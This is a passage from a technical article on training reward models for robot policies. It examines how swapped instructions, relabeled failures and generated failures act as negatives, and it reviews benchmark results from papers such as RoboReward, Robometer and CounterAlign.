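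### How reward models choose mismatched instructions

Usually the only rule is that the two instructions must be different strings. To make a negative, Nair and colleagues pair an instruction with the first and last images from an episode that has a different instruction. They acknowledge that some of these negatives are false, since two instructions can describe the same task, but report that the classifier still learned an effective reward.

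They also create negatives by swapping an episode's first and last images and keeping its instruction. This works for "open the right drawer", because the reversed episode shows the drawer closing, but not for their instruction "move the stapler", because the stapler moves in either direction.

Liang and colleagues also pair any two videos that have different instructions. They choose one of the instructions, train Robometer to prefer the video that belongs to it, and set the other video's progress to 0. The other video is a false negative if it also satisfies the chosen instruction. When two such videos look alike, the preferences cancel out to a tie, which is correct, but the progress targets of 1 and 0 average out to something in between, which is too low.

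Swapping instructions at random in a varied dataset often pairs a video with an instruction for a different scene, so a model can reject the pair without looking at what the robot does. *The Right Kind of Wrong* (Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj, 2026) found that the reward model Robometer gave a cup-stacking video a progress score of about 0.5 before any cup had moved, because some cups were already stacked. Training a policy with this reward lowered its success rate from 45% to 5%. Robometer also trains on other kinds of negatives, so such errors can't be attributed to swapping alone, but easy mismatches do little to prevent them.

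Kwok, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning*, train a model to match robot actions with an image and an instruction. They add many paraphrases of each instruction and treat every other pairing in a training batch as a negative. Their algorithm doesn't prevent two paraphrases of the same instruction from appearing in one batch, so a pairing that fits can be treated as a negative. If m of the other actions also fit, the model can assign the labeled action a probability above 1/(1 + m) only by relying on something irrelevant. Using more negatives still consistently improved the model. An action taken in one scene rarely suits the image of another, so false negatives were probably uncommon.

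Swapped instructions that still describe the video may be more common in datasets with few distinct tasks. The training data for *RynnValue* has about 3.1 million video segments but only 223,395 instructions, and one source has 320,905 segments and 348 instructions. Skipping identical instructions removes exact repeats, but a reworded version of the original instruction can still be used as a negative.

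### Measured rates

None of these robot papers reports how many of its swapped negatives are false. The best measurements come from matching images with captions, where the same problem arises. *ECCV Caption* (2022) had models propose missing matches in a popular dataset and people verify them. It found 8.47 times as many matching images and 3.58 times as many matching captions as the labels recorded.

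A caption paired with a random other image is nearly always a true mismatch. According to *Ambiguity-Aware and High-Order Relation Learning for Multi-Grained Image-Text Matching* (2025), the original test set has 5,000 images and links each caption to one of them. After people checked for more matches, the average was 8.5 images per caption. If the additional matches come from all 5,000 images, about 0.15% of random mismatches are actually matches. If they come only from the 1,261 images in the new version, the rate is 0.6%. Both figures are probably too low, because people checked only the matches that a model had proposed.

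The rate of false negatives rises sharply when training looks for difficult negatives. Kim, Shim and Lee (2025) found in *FALCON* that false negatives were far more common among the most similar candidates than in the less similar half. Some methods pick the most similar candidates and then use a pretrained model to remove the false negatives. When the removal threshold was badly chosen, up to 60% of the remaining negatives were false.

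So safer negatives tend to teach the model less. *Leap-VLA* (2026), which trains a robot policy to stay still when it can't carry out an instruction, takes the safest option. It accepts a swapped instruction only if the simulator's object list confirms that an object named in the instruction is missing from the scene. The resulting 240 episodes contain no false negatives, but a model can recognize every one of them from the first image alone. Żołna and colleagues added the done detector to counter this shortcut.

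### Swapping between moderately similar instructions

Kondoh, Ota and colleagues (2026), in *CounterAlign*, look for a middle course. They train a reward model from successful robot demonstrations, and swap two instructions only if their similarity S lies between two thresholds:

θ_min < S < θ_max

Below the lower threshold, the mismatch would be too easy to spot, and above the upper one, the new instruction might correctly describe the attempt. The thresholds appear only as symbols, so anyone reusing the method has to find the values themselves.

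The method measures the similarity of two instructions from their demonstrations, not their wording. It takes a short sequence of actions from a demonstration of one instruction and searches all the demonstrations of the other for the most similar moment, multiplying image similarity by action similarity. Two paraphrases should score high even if they share no words, because robots do the same things under both. A general instruction should also score high against a specific one if its demonstrations include the specific behavior.

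The measure has two weaknesses. The first is that if a red ball and a blue ball lie side by side, reaching for either requires nearly the same movement, so the method may exclude the swap between the two instructions, even though that swap is the one that teaches the color words. The second is that the printed formula for action similarity multiplies the cosine similarities of all the steps. Two exactly opposite movements have a cosine of −1 at each step, so over an even number of steps the product is 1, the same as for identical movements.

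Kondoh and colleagues also replace actions under the same kind of rule, and sometimes replace both the instruction and the action. When both are replaced, the resulting pair may well match, so they treat it as unlabeled and use a correction like Xu and Denil's. A second discriminator separates the demonstrated actions from the policy's actions.

They tested the method on LIBERO-PRO, starting from the pretrained policy π0.5. The table gives success rates averaged over the benchmark's four sets of tasks, with 100 trials per set. Each row from the third on adds one component.

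| Training | Objects moved | Task changed |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 26.8% | 24.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, no swaps | 37.5% | 31.3% |
| Adding swapped negatives | 38.8% | 31.8% |
| Adding a penalty on overconfident scores | 41.0% | 35.8% |
| Adding ambiguous pairs as unlabeled data | 37.5% | 40.5% |
| Adding very similar instructions when training the value estimate (full method) | 40.8% | 41.0% |

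About 40% of the improvement on changed tasks came before any swapping. The swapped negatives alone added almost nothing, and the larger gains came with the penalty and the unlabeled pairs. Differences of three or four points between rows could be due to chance. The experiments don't compare moderately similar swaps with random ones, so they don't show that the similarity limits helped.

On a physical robot, the full method beat imitation on all four tasks, with ten trials per task. At putting dishes in a rack, for example, it scored 85% compared with 60% for imitation. On CALVIN, a benchmark with more varied training data, the average number of tasks completed in a row rose only from 3.93 to 4.03. Training needed at least five H200 processors instead of one, mostly because of the additional networks.

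A single pair of thresholds may not suit every instruction. Kim and colleagues argue that the best similarity differs between examples and changes during training, so they train a small network to choose it for each example, according to how much the resulting batch improves the main model. *RzenEmbed* (2025) uses a simpler rule, which has no lower limit and drops any negative that is too similar to the correct answer. This rule would be a poor choice for the text of instructions, because sentences like "put the red ball in the box" and "put the blue ball in the box" are almost identical but have different meanings.

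### Checking the text or the video

An entailment test on text avoids that mistake. Before an attempt labeled A is given a new instruction, a language model judges whether A implies it. The test would reject C and D and accept B. It takes a moderate amount of computation, since each judgment about a pair of instructions can be reused for every attempt with those labels. A pool of 1,000 instructions has about a million ordered pairs. A pool as large as *RynnValue*'s would have about 50 billion, so the model could judge only the pairs drawn during training.

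The test must start from an instruction that the attempt satisfied. Starting from the command, A, fails for τ1, because τ1 satisfies B even though A doesn't imply B. A test that uses only text also misses side effects and facts about the scene. For example, if the only ball on the table is red, "put a ball in the box" and A describe the same outcome.

A vision-language model given the video can catch these cases. *RoboReward* uses such a check on the mismatched instructions it generates. The check requires one model call per video-instruction pair instead of one per pair of instructions, and it sometimes removes good negatives by mistake.

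Whether checking swaps is worthwhile depends on b. The earlier checker accepts 90% of true matches and 20% of false ones. For D, discarding every swap it accepts lowers the share of false negatives from 75% to 27% and raises the ideal output from 0.57 to 0.79. For an instruction with b = 0.03, doing so removes about seven correct negatives for each false one, and many of the correct ones are probably near misses. Checking therefore makes sense for general instructions but not for specific ones.

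### Giving common instructions less weight

Reducing the weight of the negatives for common instructions takes less work than checking them. With weight w, the ideal output on a true match becomes 1/(1 + wb). For D, a weight of 0.1 raises this output from 0.57 to 0.93.

But this brings back the wording shortcut from Zhou and Small's experiments. D would count ten times as much among the positives as among the negatives, so a reward model that ignored the video could score every pair containing D at 0.91. Removing D from the swaps entirely would be worse, because D would then appear only among the positives. Reducing the weight of D's positives by the same factor would prevent the shortcut, but the ideal output would go back to 0.57. The only benefit would be that D has less influence on what the network learns about other instructions.

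Xu and Denil's correction can raise the output without this imbalance if each instruction has its own η, equal to its b. People could estimate b by labeling a random sample of attempts, which is practical for a few common instructions but not for thousands of rare ones. The correction matters least for the rare ones, since at b = 0.03 the ideal output is already 0.97. For D, an estimate of 0.7 instead of the true 0.75 would still give an output of 0.93. An estimate above 0.75 would be riskier, since only a quarter of D's negatives are real failures.

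## What is lost when failures stop being negatives

After a relabeler writes a new instruction for a failed attempt, the pipeline can keep the original pair as a negative example or overwrite the old instruction with the new one. *AgentHER* treats relabeling as overwriting, since its formal definition either turns each failed run into one relabeled example or rejects it. Xu and colleagues also describe the hindsight instruction as a replacement for the original, although their algorithm trains the policy on both. Overwriting removes some of the most useful negatives for a reward model.

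### Replace, keep both or discard

In τ1 and τ2, the robot was told to "put the red ball in the box" (instruction A). In τ1 it put the blue ball in the box instead, and in τ2 it only nudged the red ball. Suppose the relabeler gives τ1 the instruction "put the blue ball in the box" (B) and τ2 the instruction "move something" (D). The dataset also contains one successful demonstration of A.

| What happens to the failures | Positives | Negatives |
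|---|---|---|
| Replace the instruction | (demonstration, A), (τ1, B), (τ2, D) | none |
| Keep both pairs | (demonstration, A), (τ1, B), (τ2, D) | (τ1, A), (τ2, A) |
| Discard the attempts | (demonstration, A) | none |

If relabeled pairs replace the failed ones, every label is 1, so a reward model that always outputs 1 has zero training loss. The same is true if the pipeline discards the failures. Keeping each failed pair as a negative alongside its relabeled pair prevents this, and the two negatives help the model learn different parts of A. A ball did go into the box in τ1, so the model has to learn that "red" matters. The red ball did move in τ2, so the model has to learn that "in the box" matters.

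Keeping both pairs also gives τ1 opposite labels under A and B, so the model can't fit them by judging the video alone. It could still use the wording shortcut and accept any video paired with B, because B has no negatives yet. Adding τ3, in which the robot was told B but boxed the red ball, gives B a negative. τ1 then matches B but not A, and τ3 matches A but not B, so neither the video nor the instruction predicts the label by itself and the model has to compare the two.

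A pipeline that replaces instructions can still make negatives by swapping, and a swap may restore the original failure (τ1, A). But if the dataset has 1,000 instructions, a random swap pairs τ1 with A only about one time in 1,000. Most other swaps produce negatives that are much easier to reject. If every attempt at A failed, replacement removes A from the dataset, so the reward model has no training pairs for an instruction the robot is still supposed to learn.

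Discarding the failures does less damage if there are demonstrations of both A and B, because swapping their instructions can teach the reward model the color words. But experts rarely nudge a ball and stop, so the reward model is still not trained on attempts like τ2.

Keeping both pairs is right only if the attempt really failed, since the original pair of a relabeled success is a false negative.

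No one seems to have published an experiment that trains the same reward model once with only the relabeled pairs and once with the original pairs as well. Zhou and Small keep the original pairs in every version of their method. The closest evidence comes from training policies. For example, *AgentHER* gained 2.5 points by also using the original pairs as examples of failure. Kirtania and colleagues keep some failed runs to prevent overconfidence, but don't compare different proportions. Xu and colleagues' groups also supply negatives for the hindsight instruction, but these train only the policy.

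A fair comparison would give both reward models the same hindsight positives and the same number of negatives. One model's negatives would include the original failures, while the other's would all be random swaps. The test would use pairs like (τ1, A) and (τ1, B), where the video is the same and a one-word difference in the instruction determines whether the attempt succeeded. Without such an experiment, the best available evidence is about how much reward models gain from failures in general.

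### Turning successes into failures

*RoboReward*, which relabels successes as failures, draws mainly on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million robot demonstrations. The researchers take up to 1,200 from each dataset in the collection and give each demonstration the top score of 5. They then keep the video and write instructions that it fails:

1. GPT-5 mini receives one frame per second and describes the scene, the robot's actions and the final state.
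2. GPT-5 mini plans four instructions that the video would fail to different degrees, for scores of 1 to 4.
3. Qwen3, a smaller language model, writes the instructions one at a time, starting with the lowest score.
4. GPT-5 mini checks the set. If the scores are inconsistent, the pipeline tries again.

For example, if a robot puts a pepper in a pot on the stove, the attempt earns partial credit for "place pepper in the shelf" because the robot handled the pepper, while it earns none for "clean the pot on the stove".

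The prompts forbid any instruction that follows from the original one or that the starting scene already satisfies. If a robot has put a blue ball in the box, the pipeline shouldn't use "put a ball in the box" as an instruction the robot failed. This rule is meant to prevent the false negatives that random swapping creates when the swapped-in instruction is general.

The researchers also cut successful videos short at early, middle and late points and keep the original instruction. GPT-5 mini checks these scores too, because a video cut near the end may already show a finished task.

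The score depends only on the final state. In the table below, the rubric comes from *RoboReward*, and the examples apply it to instruction A.

| Score | Rubric | Example for "put the red ball in the box" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No relevant change | The robot boxes the blue ball |
| 2 | A small but insufficient change | The robot nudges the red ball toward the box |
| 3 | Good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements are unmet | The robot sets the red ball down beside the box |
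| 4 | The right place and intent, but one minor requirement is unmet | The red ball is in the box, but the gripper still holds it |
| 5 | Every requirement is met | The robot releases the red ball in the box |

Handling the wrong object counts as no success, so τ1 gets the same score under A as τ4, in which the robot does nothing. This is harsh for a near miss, but training on it should make the model's output depend on which object the instruction names.

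The validation prompt may undo this, because it instructs GPT-5 mini to reject an example if the main object in the instruction doesn't match the one in the video. Applied literally, this rule would remove (τ1, A), even though the rubric lists using the wrong object as an example of a score of 1. The paper doesn't report how many wrong-object examples survived.

Liang and colleagues found that the finished model has trouble with these cases. They used the smaller RoboReward model to train a physical robot and to decide when the robot had finished a task. The model often gave the maximum score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. When the task was to put a bowl on a table, the robot reached a success rate of 55% with RoboReward and 85% with Robometer, their own model. The validation prompt is only one possible cause. *CriticHack*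 found a similar weakness in Robometer, which often couldn't tell which drawer a robot had been asked to open.

### Testing the generated failures

The RoboReward benchmark measures mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted score and the correct one. If all five scores were equally common, a model that always predicted 3 would have an error of 1.2, and one that always predicted 5 would have an error of 2.

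The researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter model on different parts of the data. The first row shows the model before any reward training. The second column of results covers only RoboArena, a collection of real robot-policy attempts scored by people.

| Training data | Whole benchmark | RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 1.032 | 0.929 |
| No generated failures | 1.450 | 0.797 |
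| Rewritten instructions, but no shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Full data | 0.845 | 0.806 |

Without generated failures, training made the model much worse on the whole benchmark. This is probably because all the remaining failures came from RoboArena, which uses a single type of robot. Every example from the other datasets had a score of 5, so the model could learn to give high scores whenever the video showed a different kind of robot.

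Rewriting the instructions removed most of the damage, but the model was still slightly worse than before training. It became better than the original model only when the researchers also added the shortened videos. They didn't test shortened videos without rewritten instructions, so we can't tell whether the rewriting was necessary for that improvement.

On RoboArena, the generated failures barely changed the error, which was 0.806 with them and 0.797 without them. The 7,337 RoboArena attempts already in the training data may have made them unnecessary, or generated failures may be too unlike real ones to help. Training a version without the RoboArena data could distinguish between these explanations, but the researchers don't report one.

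The large improvement on the whole benchmark is less impressive than it looks, because a model can raise its average partly by learning how the pipeline that produced the training data assigns scores. That pipeline also produced the failures in 22 of the benchmark's 23 subsets, which come from the demonstration datasets. RoboArena is the remaining subset, and it counts as only one of the 23 in the average even though it provides 1,000 of the 2,831 test examples.

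A person verified every test example but could also read GPT-5 mini's reasons for accepting the score. The researchers discarded an example when the person disagreed, so the benchmark has no cases where the person caught a mistake by GPT-5 mini. This may favor models that judge videos the way GPT-5 mini does. On RoboArena, the untrained 8-billion-parameter Qwen model did slightly better than GPT-5 mini, with an error of 0.847 to GPT-5 mini's 0.862. On the other subsets, its error was 0.894, compared with 0.683 for GPT-5 mini. Those subsets also show different robots and scenes, so shared judgments may explain only part of the gap.

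The robot experiments are better evidence that generated failures are useful. A WidowX arm trained with the 8-billion-parameter reward model improved its success rate from 5% to 50% at moving a toy monkey onto a towel, and from 10% to 80% at opening a drawer. The reward model's training data contained no real failures from this type of robot. With rewards from a person, the rates were 75% and 90%. With rewards from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robotics, they were 10% and 45%. The experiments didn't include a robot trained with a reward model that lacked the generated failures, so they don't show how much those failures contributed.

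### Comparing real failures with successes

Using a real failure as a negative requires deciding how bad it was. A robot may approach the red ball, lift it, drop it and start again, and someone would have to score each stage. Liang and colleagues avoid this by training Robometer on comparisons. They show the model a failed attempt and a successful one for the same instruction and train it to prefer the success, so the failed attempt (τ1, A) is useful even without a score.

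Robometer's dataset has more than a million videos, including many failures from robot evaluations and simulators. Liang and colleagues tested how well different versions of the model ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts in new scenes, using a rank correlation that is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one. Training only on progress in successful videos gave 0.31. Adding comparisons without real failures raised it to 0.54, and adding the failures raised it to 0.64. The average gap between the final scores of successes and failures also grew, from 0.24 to 0.32.

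The improvement was larger in simulation, where adding failures raised the rank correlation from 0.74 to 0.92. But the simulated failures, in both the training and test tasks, came from adding random noise to the actions in successful demonstrations. Adding 1,929 failures to 1,709 successes also more than doubled the training data. The smaller improvement in new scenes is therefore more informative.

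In another test, they removed one type of comparison at a time:

| Comparisons used in training | Rank correlation | Difference between success and failure scores |
|---|---|---|
| All types | 0.643 | 0.320 |
| No videos played partly backward | 0.480 | 0.150 |
| No swapped instructions | 0.560 | 0.260 |
| No real failures or partial successes | 0.585 | 0.235 |

Removing the backward videos hurt most, so artificial negatives can be very effective. A backward video can show an object leaving the place where the robot put it, which looks like a robot undoing its own work. Real failures still added something that the backward videos and swapped instructions didn't. The effects of removing real failures and removing swaps are too close to say which matters more, especially since the two measures disagree.

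In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue that reward models for robots need many more real failures. They compared three reward models with people's rankings of RoboArena attempts. The models were a version of ReWiND, which learns from rewound successes; GVL, which prompts a general vision-language model, here GPT-5; and Robo-Dopamine, a vision-language model trained to estimate progress.

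The models matched human judgments on 72% to 77% of pairs for picking up and placing objects, but on only 52% to 62% for using tools, where guessing would give 50%. They tended to reward movement that looked like progress. In one video, the robot had to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models kept increasing the reward.

Tian and colleagues then added failure examples to GVL's prompt. Written descriptions of common failures barely helped. Adding videos of real failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks. Accuracy on pouring and using tools improved by about 10%, but only when the examples also included a reward for each moment of the video.

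These results support using real failures, but only for prompting. The examples came from the same benchmark and tasks as the test, so they also gave the model information about what people tend to dislike about each task. The moment-by-moment rewards came from GVL itself. The researchers sampled ten sets of these rewards for each pair of attempts and kept one that agreed with the human preference.

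Tian and colleagues respond to several objections. One is that pretrained models have already learned from internet videos of accidents and mistakes. They answer that those videos rarely show robots and don't come with human judgments of what the robot should have done. Another objection is that cameras miss important information, such as how firmly a robot is gripping something. This is true, but people could judge the same videos without that information.

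A third objection is that reward models could estimate their own uncertainty, which would take less work than collecting failures. Tian and colleagues reply that it is very hard to calibrate a model's false positives when all the data are positive. The reply is strong because the false positive rate is the share of failures that a model accepts, and measuring it requires failures. A pipeline that overwrites the instruction for every failed attempt has the same problem, even if it started with thousands of failures.

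### Which failures help most

Robots' own mistakes aren't the only possible source of realistic failures. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues compared four sources on five tasks, including pouring from a cup and removing a lid from a pot:

- An operator guided the robot arm through a failure by hand, put the objects back, and replayed the motion on camera.
- A pretrained policy, π0, attempted the task on the robot.
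- A person failed the task on purpose with their own hands.
- A program altered a successful attempt in a simulated copy of the scene, for example by opening the gripper too early.

Every failure kept its original instruction and got a score between 0 and 1 for partial success. The researchers trained a separate version of Robometer on each source, along with the same successful demonstrations. They then used these reward models to improve π0 on three of the tasks.

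The average success rate after this training was 40% with the original Robometer and between 60% and 73.3% with the four adapted versions. Failures guided by hand gave the highest average but took the most work. The sources that took less work came close, even though human hands and simulated scenes look different from a real robot.

Each average covers 60 trials, so the difference between 60% and 73.3% could easily be chance. The improvement over 40% is more convincing, but much of it comes from stacking cups, the task where the original Robometer had made the policy worse. If the success rate on that task had stayed at 45% instead of falling to 5%, the original Robometer's average would have been about 53%.

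After each attempt, the researchers also combined Robometer's progress scores with a person's judgment of whether the robot had succeeded. The results therefore show that failures can improve the guidance a reward model gives during an attempt, but not that the model could judge success on its own.

To compare more versions, the researchers had people score 250 attempts by two other policies. With five examples per task, all four sources improved Robometer. Human videos improved its rankings more than the policy's own attempts did. This is surprising because a policy's own attempts should contain the mistakes the reward model will have to judge. But the test included no attempts by π0, so it couldn't show whether training a reward model on π0's mistakes makes it better at judging π0.

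More failures didn't always help. Ten policy attempts per task worked as well as five failures guided by hand, but twenty made the reward model worse than the original Robometer. Simulated failures also helped at up to ten per task but did harm at 25 to 30. However, the number of training steps grew in proportion to the number of examples, so the larger sets may have done harm because the model trained for too long rather than because the extra failures were bad. Repeating the test with a fixed number of steps would help settle this.

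The same failures had little effect on GVL when the researchers put five of them in its prompt. This seems to conflict with Tian and colleagues' results, but the two tests differed. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues used GPT-4o, an older model than GPT-5, and gave it only one score for each example. Tian and colleagues also described the failures in words, and their largest gains required rewards for each moment.

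The human-scored test only weakly predicted which reward model would train the best policy. Across 15 combinations of reward model and task, the robot's success rate had a correlation of 0.40 with ranking quality, which could be chance (p = 0.14), and 0.24 with the ability to separate successes from failures. *RoboReward* reported a much stronger correlation in simulation, but its comparison included an untrained model and versions from early in training, so the models probably differed more in quality. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues' test did identify the original Robometer as a poor reward for stacking cups.
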